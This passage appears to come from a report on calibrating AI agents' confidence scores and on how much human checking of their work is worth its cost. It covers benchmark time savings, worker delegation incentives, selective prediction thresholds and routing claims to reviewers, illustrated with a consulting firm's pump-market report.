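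Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained a calibrator that scores individual tokens. They call the model being assessed the student and the larger model that provides reference answers the expert. A student's token counts as correct if it matches the expert's token at the same position. The calibrator learns which patterns in the student's activations tend to accompany a match, so it can estimate the probability of a match in new text without the expert's answer.

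Ermilova and colleagues combined these estimates with ordinary token probabilities and entropies into 15 indicators, and trained a classifier to predict whether a whole answer was right. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so chance is 50%. Using all 15 indicators, a simple classifier scored 66–84% on medical questions, depending on the student, and 78% on short programs. Adding the calibrator scores helped most in those two fields. In mathematics the gains were mixed, and the same classifier fell to 50–52% when trained on one batch of problems and tested on the next, which had a different proportion of right answers.

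The token score can indicate that a passage resembles what the expert would have written, but not that the passage is true, as Ermilova and colleagues acknowledge. If the expert would also have written "5%", the wrong duty gets a high score, and a correct sentence can get a low score if its wording differs from the expert's. The calibrator also covers only tokens that appear at least 1,000 times in its training data. For one medical model, that was 851 of 38,926 different tokens, so rare terms are the most likely to go unscored. Each new student model or field needs its own calibrator.

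### Correcting a score with past results

A team that has kept a record of checked claims can correct an agent's stated confidence. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, with the one condition that the curve never falls. Suppose the consulting firm has checked 400 of an agent's earlier claims, 100 at each of four levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
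|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 66% |
| 80% | 82 | 80% |
| 90% | 78 | 80% |
| 100% | 96 | 96% |

Accuracy drops from 82% to 78% between the second and third levels. The curve can't fall, so the method merges the two levels and assigns both their average accuracy, 80%. The other two levels keep their observed accuracy.

The correction can greatly reduce calibration error, but it does little to improve discrimination because it never ranks a claim with lower stated confidence above one with higher. If an agent states 99% confidence for every claim and 95% of the claims are right, the corrected score is 95% for every claim. This is the case in the first row of the earlier table, where the score doesn't help reviewers choose which claims to check.

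*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses isotonic regression in a system that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. TrustBench first collects an agent's stated confidence on test questions in medicine, finance and general knowledge, and a language model grades the answers. It then fits a separate curve for each agent and field. A larger model, GPT-OSS:20B, was consistently overconfident, while smaller ones such as Llama3:8B tended to be underconfident or erratic. The pattern also varied by field.

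A firm therefore can't use a curve fitted to another agent, or assume that one fitted to market sizes will work for import licences. It would also need to refit the curve when the supplier replaces the model. TrustBench's curves also predict the grades that a small language model gives, so the corrected confidence will be too high where that grader marks wrong answers as right.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether corrected confidence scores could be used to stop an agent's harmful actions, which included unsafe doses, transactions that broke financial rules and unsupported statements. Using the score alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Adding checks on citations, the age of information and safety rules cut them to about 10–13% of their original number, so most of the benefit came from checks that didn't rely on the agent's own confidence.

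### How readers interpret confidence

Even a good confidence score has to reach readers in a form they understand. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the gap between models' confidence, taken from token probabilities, and people's estimates of whether the models were right. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

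The models' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' estimates based on the models' ordinary explanations. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", with no evidence of a real difference. A reader of the pump report could make the same mistake by trusting a claim because it comes with a full paragraph of explanation.

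In that experiment, the explanations also expressed low, medium or high confidence, whatever the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, though, because most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Better confidence scores can direct a reviewer to a doubtful claim, but someone still has to know or find the correct one.

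Small changes in wording have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of how people respond to expressions of certainty, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
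| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These figures come from a simulated trivia task, not real model answers. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people answering medical questions. Participants who saw these expressions relied less on the model's wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves, particularly when the model used the first person, as in the title. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) summarize that experiment and also stress that the effect depends on the phrasing.

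Words for confidence are also imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten speakers of each of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases conveyed. The average range for a phrase was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into low-certainty phrases than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into high-certainty phrases. Reviewers can use a hedge to spot a doubtful claim, but not to reliably tell 80% confidence from 95%. A translated report may also convey a different level of doubt from the original.

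### Confidence over a whole task

A manager may want a single score for the finished report. Multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't reliably produce one, because errors in different steps can be related. For two steps with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being right, Lin and colleagues give the formula

chance that both are right = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between success in the two steps. If each step is 90% reliable, the product is 81%, but the true figure can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The range widens with the number of steps. In the earlier example of 50 steps at 99% each, the chance that every step is right can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, not just the 61% that independent errors would give. Perfectly calibrated scores for the steps therefore don't guarantee a calibrated score for the task.

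Lin and colleagues also tested agents' stated confidence on tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. Stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. Managers should therefore evaluate an agent's confidence scores separately for early and late stages.

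Two methods try to do better by learning from the outcomes of complete tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026) trains a separate calibrator on features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the model was in its first steps and how its confidence changed. The paper reports better calibration and discrimination, including on new kinds of task without retraining. This is more encouraging than the uneven transfer Ermilova and colleagues found for their token scores. However, training data take a lot of work to collect, because each example requires a complete run and a judgement of whether it succeeded.

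The other method trains the agent itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent makes several attempts at each task and states its confidence at every step, and training rewards it when that confidence matches the outcome. On simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. If this holds for business work, the agent's stated confidence would help the consulting team decide which parts of a report to give it, but would be less help in choosing between two drafts of the same part.

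## How much checking is worth its cost?

Confidence scores can help Ana decide which claims to check first, but not when to stop. Checking takes time on every task but helps only when it finds an error.

### Review the result, and redo it if it fails

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, give the simplest way to work out whether an agent saves time once someone has reviewed its work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. Experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. Then

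expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review the result, *w* the chance that the result is usable, and *H* the time to do the job by hand.

On 220 of the tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and experts rated its work better than the professional's 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the other 61% by hand, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes. Experts preferred the older GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, so the expected time with that model is 464 minutes, an hour longer than doing the work by hand.

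The professional pays for the review every time, and gets something back only when the result is usable. Using the model therefore saves time only if

*w* > (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*.

With GPT-5's times, the break-even point is about 28%. It would barely change if the model worked instantly, because the reviewer's work takes up nearly all of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider asking the model to try again until it succeeds, which takes (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w* on average, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures. The professional may improve the instructions after a failure and review the next version faster, in which case retrying would take less time than the formula predicts. But METR found that GPT-5 failed at some tasks on every attempt, and the professional would keep reviewing bad drafts of those.

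GPT-5's 39% is now out of date. In the autumn of 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The best model scored only 12% on the harder tasks in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which include finance and law. The table uses each score as the chance of a usable result and combines it with GDPval's times.

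| Chance of a usable result | Expected time | Compared with 404 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (best model in GDPx) | 469 minutes | 65 lost |
| 12.5% (GPT-4o in GDPval) | 464 minutes | 60 lost |
| 39% (GPT-5 in GDPval) | 360 minutes | 44 saved |
| 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5 in APEX-Agents) | 212 minutes | 192 saved |

The first and last rows are only illustrations, because the benchmarks score work differently and the real times for their tasks may differ greatly from GDPval's. Still, they show that the latest models can slow a professional down if the task is hard enough.

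Short, well-defined tasks are at the other extreme. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test by Mercor, which sells data for evaluating AI. Twelve junior accountants averaged about 37% on four simplified accounting tasks, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. On such tasks, reviewing the output accounts for almost the whole cost of using the agent. The accountants' scores also show a flaw in the formula, which assumes that a person who redoes the job will get it right.

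GDPval's averages probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average time a task takes by hand can reproduce the published savings. But the models won less often on longer tasks, so a disproportionate share of their failures were on the jobs that take longest to redo. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of 100-minute and 700-minute tasks, and fails 40% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. Multiplying the average failure rate (60%) by the average time (400 minutes) gives 240 minutes of redoing per task. The actual average is (0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 700) ÷ 2, or 300 minutes. An hour's difference would eliminate GPT-5's saving.

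The tasks also came with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions and left out details such as where to find the data. They also excluded tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, the kind needed for the pump report.

### What a missed error costs

The formula assumes that the reviewer can tell which results are usable. In GDPval, even experts in the same occupation agreed only 71% of the time, and they had another piece of work for comparison. A reviewer who has only the agent's version can easily accept work that is correct but incomplete.

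Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for tax work, gives the example of a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or ran late. A reviewer who checked the answer to her question would find no error.

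Missed errors even look like savings. If a reviewer catches a share *D* of the unusable results and never rejects a usable one, the expected time becomes

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *D* × *H*.

A reviewer who catches every unusable GPT-5 result spends 360 minutes per task on average. One who catches half spends 237 minutes, but 30% of the work they pass on is unusable. A firm that records only hours will count the time reviewers saved by missing errors as time saved by the agent.

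The amount of work to redo also depends on what counts as unusable. GDPval's formula counts every result that didn't beat the professional's as a failure. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If those proportions hold for all the work that didn't win, a firm that redoes only the bad and catastrophic results will redo about 18% of all results. The expected time then falls to 185 minutes, less than half the time the work takes by hand.

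Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It is simple to add. Let *L* be the loss from passing on an unusable result, and measure everything in money. Each error that the reviewer catches costs *H* to redo instead of *L*, so a review pays for itself if

*R* < (1 − *w*) × *D* × (*L* − *H*).

In GDPval, reviewing a result cost $86 on average, and doing the job by hand cost $361. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of unusable results, which are then redone by hand. If the agent is right 75.5% of the time, a full review is worthwhile when an unusable result would cost more than about $950. If the agent is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about $14,700. More accurate agents therefore need less checking on routine work, but not on work where one mistake would be ruinous. If a wrong duty figure led the pump manufacturer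 to build its assembly plant in the wrong country, the loss would far exceed both thresholds.

### When the worker decides how much to check

These sums have one person paying for the check and bearing the loss. In a firm, the analyst does the checking, and the firm suffers most of the damage from a missed error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what follows. A worker decides what share *d* of tasks to give to an agent and how much effort to put into checking the results. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task themselves. Let *a* be the agent's chance of being right, *h* the worker's own chance, and *D* the share of the agent's errors that the worker detects. Then

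chance of success = (1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *D* × *h*.

The three terms cover tasks the worker does correctly by hand, tasks the agent gets right, and agent errors that the worker detects and corrects. In the paper's main example, the agent is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker delegates everything and detects 60% of the errors, the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 81%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

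| | Agent right 65% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does everything by hand | 75% | 75% |
| Worker delegates without checking | 65% | 90% |
| Worker delegates and detects 60% of errors | 81% | 94.5% |

With the weaker agent, delegating a task and checking the result is better than working by hand only if the worker detects more than 38% of the errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 31% of the errors that broke accounting rules. At that rate, the success rate would be 73%, and the worker would do better without the agent.

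The formula leaves out false alarms. If the worker also rejected and redid 10% of the better agent's correct results, a quarter of those would come out wrong, and success would drop from 94.5% to about 92%.

### Small differences in skill, sudden switches

To predict what a worker will do, Huang and colleagues give each outcome a value in points. In their main example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand costs up to 5 points, depending on how efficient the worker is, and checking at full effort costs 1. The agent's own work is free. Each additional unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last:

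*D* = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × skill × effort),

where skill and effort both run from 0 to 1. The worker chooses whatever gives the highest expected value after costs. Three patterns can result, which are working by hand, delegating with checks, and delegating without them.

Consider two analysts who can each do a task by hand at a cost of 1 point. If they checked the agent's work at full effort, the first would catch 41% of its errors and the second 42%. Both expect 3.5 points per task when they work by hand. If they delegate and choose their best level of checking, the first expects 3.49 points and the second 3.52. So the first does everything by hand, while the second delegates everything and checks at about three-quarters of full effort.

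The switch is sudden because, at a given level of checking, every delegated task changes the worker's expected points by the same amount. The worker does best by delegating every task if that amount is slightly above zero, and by delegating none if it is slightly below. A difference of one percentage point in the ability to catch errors is therefore enough to make these two analysts work in very different ways, which a manager might mistake for a difference in attitude.

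The more skilled analyst also produces slightly worse work, catching about 35% of the errors at that level of effort and succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 75% by hand. The effort saved makes the change worthwhile for the analyst but not for the employer.

The model's boundary between unchecked and checked delegation is gradual, with checking effort rising from zero as skill improves. The switch from working by hand to delegating also becomes more gradual when Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, such as the difficulty of fitting an agent into more of one's work. Workers near that boundary then delegate some tasks and keep others. Real workers can also tell easy tasks from hard ones, so a whole department probably won't switch at once.

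### How a better agent can lower quality

Suppose a third analyst also works by hand at a cost of 1 point but would catch at most 17% of the agent's errors when checking. With an agent that is right 65% of the time, delegating without checks is worth 3.1 points and working by hand is worth 3.5, so the analyst works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. The firm then buys an agent that is right 70% of the time, which raises the value of unchecked delegation to 3.8 points. Checking still isn't worth the effort, so the analyst delegates everything unchecked and the success rate falls to 70%.

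The work got worse even though the agent improved and the analyst made a sensible choice. In this example, that can happen only while the agent is less accurate than the analyst. Once the agent is right 90% of the time, even delegating without checking beats the analyst's 75%. The risk is greatest with agents that are good enough to tempt people to delegate but still worse than they are at the task. For a consultant who knows the client, this risk may remain in the parts of a report that depend on the client's situation long after the agent has become better at the arithmetic.

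Businesses seem to delegate more as models improve. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled in seven months, and that use grew faster where performance on GDPval had improved more. These figures measure requests, so they don't show whether people also check less.

### Why workers check less than their employers want

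Even when a better agent raises quality, reduced checking can offset some of the gain. In Huang and colleagues' example, the best checker would catch two-thirds of the errors at full effort and can do a task by hand at a cost of 1 point. The employer gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the worker's costs. The table applies these figures to this worker and to the employer.

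| | Agent right 65% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Effort the worker chooses | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Errors detected | 61% | 27% |
| Chance of success | 81% | 92% |
| Effort the employer would choose | 1 | 1 |
| Errors detected | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of success | 82.5% | 95% |

When only one result in ten is wrong, most checks find nothing, and the worker cuts back sharply on checking, though the employer would still want full effort. Raising success from 92% to 95% is worth about 0.8 points to the employer and costs it less than 0.3. The same improvement is worth about 0.4 points to the worker and costs the worker more than 0.8.

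The worker in this example knows exactly how accurate the agent is, so trust can be perfectly calibrated while the firm still gets less checking than it wants. Training staff to judge the agent's accuracy better wouldn't make up the shortfall. Mistaken beliefs add to the problem. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the agent, harmful delegation became more common, and when workers underestimated it, more of them worked by hand.

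The conflict depends on an assumption about who bears the consequences. Huang and colleagues require that

employer's stakes > employer's share of the worker's costs × worker's stakes,

where the stakes are the difference between the value of a success and that of a failure. In the example, this is 26 > 0.3 × 14. The assumption is realistic for a salaried analyst, who might get a reprimand for an error that loses the firm a client. It is less obviously true of an auditor who signs an opinion and could lose their licence. With these numbers, a worker whose own stakes exceeded about 87 points would check more than the employer wanted. If the worker and employer had the same stakes and the employer bore the full cost of the effort, they would agree on how much to check, and access to an agent could never make the employer worse off.

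It also matters that the employer judges results and can't dictate how carefully people check. If it can observe the checking, it can pay for it. In the example with the 90% agent, a reward of 0.2 points for full effort, scaled down for less, would lead the best checker to detect about 35% of errors instead of 27%. This assumes that the employer can measure real effort. A firm that counted ticked boxes or minutes with a document open might get more of those without more careful checking. In the model, paying more for successful results leads some workers to check more, but the employer pays more for every success, including those that would have happened anyway.

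Huang and colleagues find that deadlines and limits on mental effort can make both manual work and careful checking impossible, leaving only light checking or none. A manager who rewards volume adds to the pressure to check less, since in a study by Ma and colleagues, the participants who understood their work best had completed the least.

Most of the model's other simplifications matter less. Huang and colleagues vary task difficulty, let workers repair an error without redoing the whole task, and allow several rounds of checking. The same three patterns of work still appear, and rational workers can still delegate too much. These variations test whether the conclusions hold under different assumptions, but only data on real workers can show how common excessive delegation is.

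Huang and colleagues apply their model to real data only once, and the sample is too small to test it. They took the records of one clinician reading chest X-rays and counted a reading as correct if it matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with an AI's output available, while the AI alone got 14 (36.8%). The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The model's formula implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one-case difference between the clinician with the AI and the AI alone. They present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

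### Time spent checking in accounting and finance

Companies that sell finance software produce much of the data on how long professionals spend checking AI. TechFinitive's *Sage study shows finance teams lose 13 hours a week verifying AI* describes a survey by the research firm IDC of more than 2,000 senior finance leaders, conducted for the accounting software company Sage. According to the survey, finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output. In the United States, nearly half reported 15 hours or more.

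If 13 hours is the figure for one person, it is about a third of a 40-hour week. But the article's headline attributes the hours to finance teams, while its text attributes them to finance professionals, and a team of ten could spare 13 hours far more easily. The total also includes defending figures to colleagues as well as checking them, and that is part of the job whoever produced the figures. The hours are respondents' own estimates.

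The survey also found that nearly three-quarters of respondents would reject an AI tool that couldn't explain its answers, even if its maker claimed 99% accuracy. Sage has an interest in this finding because it can sell explanations as a feature of its software.

Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, covers a report by Datarails, another finance software company. The report found that finance teams were spending more time checking AI output and that the vast majority of chief financial officers didn't trust AI to produce material ready for the board. Gaetano (2026), in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, describes the same problem in accounting, although "partially" means that AI still saved time overall.

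Professional bodies have less to gain than vendors from selling a particular tool. ACCA's *AI driving increased use of real-time data by accountants* (2026) announces a survey by two accountancy bodies in which most respondents had concerns about the integrity of AI-generated analysis. This finding supports the vendors' picture of widespread doubt, but it does not show how long checking takes. The 109 minutes in GDPval are better evidence of that, because software timed the reviewers. They are still an imperfect guide to an ordinary working week, because OpenAI paid those experts specifically to grade the work.

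A finance team also can't tell from hours of checking alone whether an agent is worth using. At GDPval's average review time, 13 hours is enough to check about seven pieces of work. If the agent succeeds 75.5% of the time, using it for those seven tasks saves about 23 hours after checking and redoing. If it succeeds as rarely as GPT-4o did, the team spends the same 13 hours checking but loses about seven hours overall. To tell the difference, the team would also have to record how often it redid the agent's work and how long the work would have taken by hand.

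## Which outputs should go to which reviewer?

The comparison between the cost of a review and the loss it prevents also works for a single claim, where it can show who should do the reviewing. Correcting one claim usually costs little, so the rule is simpler than for a whole piece of work. A review is worth paying for if

chance that the claim is wrong × loss if it is × reviewer's detection rate > cost of the review.

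The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents. Here are three claims from the pump report, with invented figures:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Reviewer's detection rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statutory requirement for imported pumps | 4% | $50,000 | Lawyer, 90% | $1,800 | $60 |
| The size of the pump market | 10% | $2,000 | Analyst, 70% | $140 | $20 |
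| A background sentence about the climate | 2% | $50 | Analyst, 80% | $0.80 | $10 |

The lawyer should check the statutory requirement and the analyst should check the market size, but nobody should check the background sentence. The market size is the claim most likely to be wrong, yet checking the statutory requirement prevents about 13 times as much loss.

Dividing the cost of the review by the product of the loss and the detection rate gives a break-even chance of error. It is 0.13% for the statutory requirement, 1.4% for the market size and 25% for the background sentence. A firm that reviewed only claims with less than 95% confidence would skip the statutory requirement, which is 96% likely to be right, even though its 4% chance of error is well above the break-even. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a version of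 the rule for data that software reads from invoices and bank statements, and concludes that no single threshold suits every field. The paper is theoretical and reports no test on real documents.

The chance of error can be estimated from past checks or a confidence score, but the loss is usually a guess. A rough guess is often enough. The lawyer's check would still be worth its cost if the true loss were $2,500 instead of $50,000.

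### When the lawyer runs out of time

The rule assumes that the firm can buy as much review as it wants. At $240 an hour, the $60 check takes the lawyer 15 minutes. If the lawyer has only 45 minutes for the report, four claims that are all worth checking have to compete:

| Claim for the lawyer | Expected loss prevented | Time needed | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distributor's exclusivity under its contract | $2,400 | 45 minutes | $3,200 |
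| The statutory requirement | $1,800 | 15 minutes | $7,200 |
| The type of import licence | $1,200 | 15 minutes | $4,800 |
| A labelling rule | $900 | 15 minutes | $3,600 |

With unlimited time, the contract would come first because checking it brings the largest benefit, even after the lawyer's fee. But it comes last if there are only 45 minutes, because the other three checks together take the same time and prevent $3,900 of expected loss, compared with $2,400 for the contract.

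Ranking by benefit per hour is only an approximation, because the lawyer can't usefully check a third of a contract. If the report had no statutory requirement, a lawyer following the ranking would check the licence and the labelling rule. This would prevent $2,100 in losses, less than checking the contract alone would, and leave 15 minutes unused.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider whether the reviewer can repair the error. They built a test of 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. One queue ranked answers only by the estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how serious and how repairable the suspected type of error was. Nearly all 144 answers selected by each queue were wrong, but about 43 were repairable in the risk-only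 queue, compared with about 102 in the other.

Despite this gain, the second queue left more serious errors unreviewed overall. It caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope. Applying the duty on complete pumps to a company that ships parts is close to that kind of error. Park and colleagues also set the repairability values themselves and gave no credit for deleting a claim that nobody could repair, although deleting a wrong claim from a client report often prevents most of the harm.

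The same principle applies to stepping in while an agent is still working. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), small agents attempted simulated household tasks, and a controller could hand a task to a stronger model. In offline tests, handing over was the best choice in 46% of the situations with a high risk of failure. In another 48%, giving up was best because the stronger model would have failed too. Improving the calibration of the risk score couldn't separate these cases, because it didn't change their ranking by risk.

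Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a controller on what happened when the helper took over. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% of the time and the agents succeeded on 45%. A controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48% of the time, and the agents succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, and the helper was a model, not a person. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) describes a similar test with human readers. Picking cases where the reader's opinion was likely to change the decision worked better than picking the closest calls, but only where the payoffs left room for a different decision.

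### Accepting answers above a threshold

Selective prediction is the simplest formal method for deciding what to review. The system accepts an answer if its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains, which in a firm means passing the claim to a reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1970. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual recipe for language models:

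1. Choose a target error rate for the answers that the system accepts.
2. Take a set of earlier answers that people have marked right or wrong.
3. Find the loosest threshold at which the error rate among accepted answers in that set stays within the target.
4. Apply the threshold to new answers.

In an earlier example of confidence scores for the pump report, 160 claims scored 98.75% and 40 scored 80%. A 90% threshold would accept the 160 claims, two of them wrong, and send the other 40 to Ana. The error rate among the accepted claims would be 1.25%.

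The loosest threshold that meets a target error rate in one sample tends to exceed that rate later, because it may have met the target by luck. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested such thresholds on six datasets covering content moderation, safety and search results. Simple methods of choosing the threshold exceeded the target error rate in roughly half the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test, which builds in a margin for chance.

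Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how to calculate such a margin. If *n* is the number of accepted answers in the checked sample and *δ* the risk one is willing to take that the guarantee fails, then

upper limit on the error rate = observed error rate + √(ln(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*n*).

If 6 of 300 accepted claims were wrong, the observed error rate is 2%. For *δ* = 10%, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the firm can guarantee only that the error rate is below about 9%. Results vary little when errors are rare, and a more complicated formula that uses this fact lowers the limit to about 6%. The firm then tests thresholds from the strictest downwards, stops at the first one whose upper limit exceeds the target, and uses the last one that passed. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also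 uses an upper limit of this kind to set its threshold.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average error rate among accepted answers is no higher than the target. It applies to the accepted answers as a group, so any particular claim may still be wrong.

Kotte also gives the smallest share of answers that any such method must withhold. If *μ* is the model's overall error rate and *α* the target, then

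share withheld ≥ (*μ* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*).

Reducing the pump report's error rate from 5% to 2% means withholding at least seven of its 200 claims. Withholding only seven would require a score that ranked the wrong claims last. The example with two levels of confidence withholds 40. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a way to train a language model to improve this ranking directly.

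All these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the checked ones. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among accepted answers also exceeded the target. A consulting firm would run the same risk if it set a threshold using market reports on Europe and applied it to reports on a country about which the agent has much less information.

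### Taking the reviewer's errors into account

Selective prediction accounts only for the model's chance of error, but a reviewer can be wrong too. If the agent has a 70% chance of choosing the right tariff category and the available analyst has a 60% chance, passing the question to the analyst makes a correct answer less likely. According to Alves and colleagues, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018 to address this problem.

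A learning-to-defer system trains a router to send each case to either the model or the expert. It learns from past cases that include the correct answer, the model's answer and the expert's answer, and training penalises it when the one it chose was wrong. The best possible router picks whichever is more likely to be right. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag showed that the original training objective wouldn't necessarily lead to this router, even with unlimited data, and proposed one that would. With enough data, a router trained on their objective approaches the best division of cases between model and expert, but this doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

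The method also assumes that the expert will keep performing as they did in the training data. Huang and colleagues object that such systems usually treat human accuracy as fixed, whereas in their own model workers check less as the agent improves. A router that relied on last year's record could then send claims to a reviewer who now checks less carefully.

Early systems trained the model and the router together, which a firm that rents its language model can't do. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) uses a two-stage approach that trains only the router and leaves the models unchanged. It addresses a familiar problem in offices, where a few experts are the best choice for most cases.

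Those experts have limited time, so the best reviewer for a claim isn't always the one who should get it. Imagine two claims with an expected loss of $2,000 each and a lawyer who can check only one:

| | Lawyer finds | Analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about a customs penalty | 90% | 20% |
| Errors about a registration fee | 95% | 85% |

The lawyer is better than the analyst at checking both the penalty and the registration fee, and is best at checking the fee. But they prevent $3,500 of expected loss if the lawyer checks the penalty and the analyst checks the fee, compared with $2,300 if they swap. The better assignment depends on how much the lawyer adds to what the analyst would have found.

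Alves and colleagues built a system that makes this calculation for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that the software's own decision is right. Another estimates each expert's chance of error on each kind of case, and needs only one expert's answer per past case. An optimiser then assigns all the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more work than they can handle. In tests on bank fraud alerts, this lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the result shows that the optimiser works when its estimates of the experts' errors are roughly right. To make those estimates, a firm would first have to collect enough checked decisions from each reviewer.

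A reviewer's backlog also has a cost, because each new claim delays the ones behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this in a system for language models. It sends an answer to an expert if

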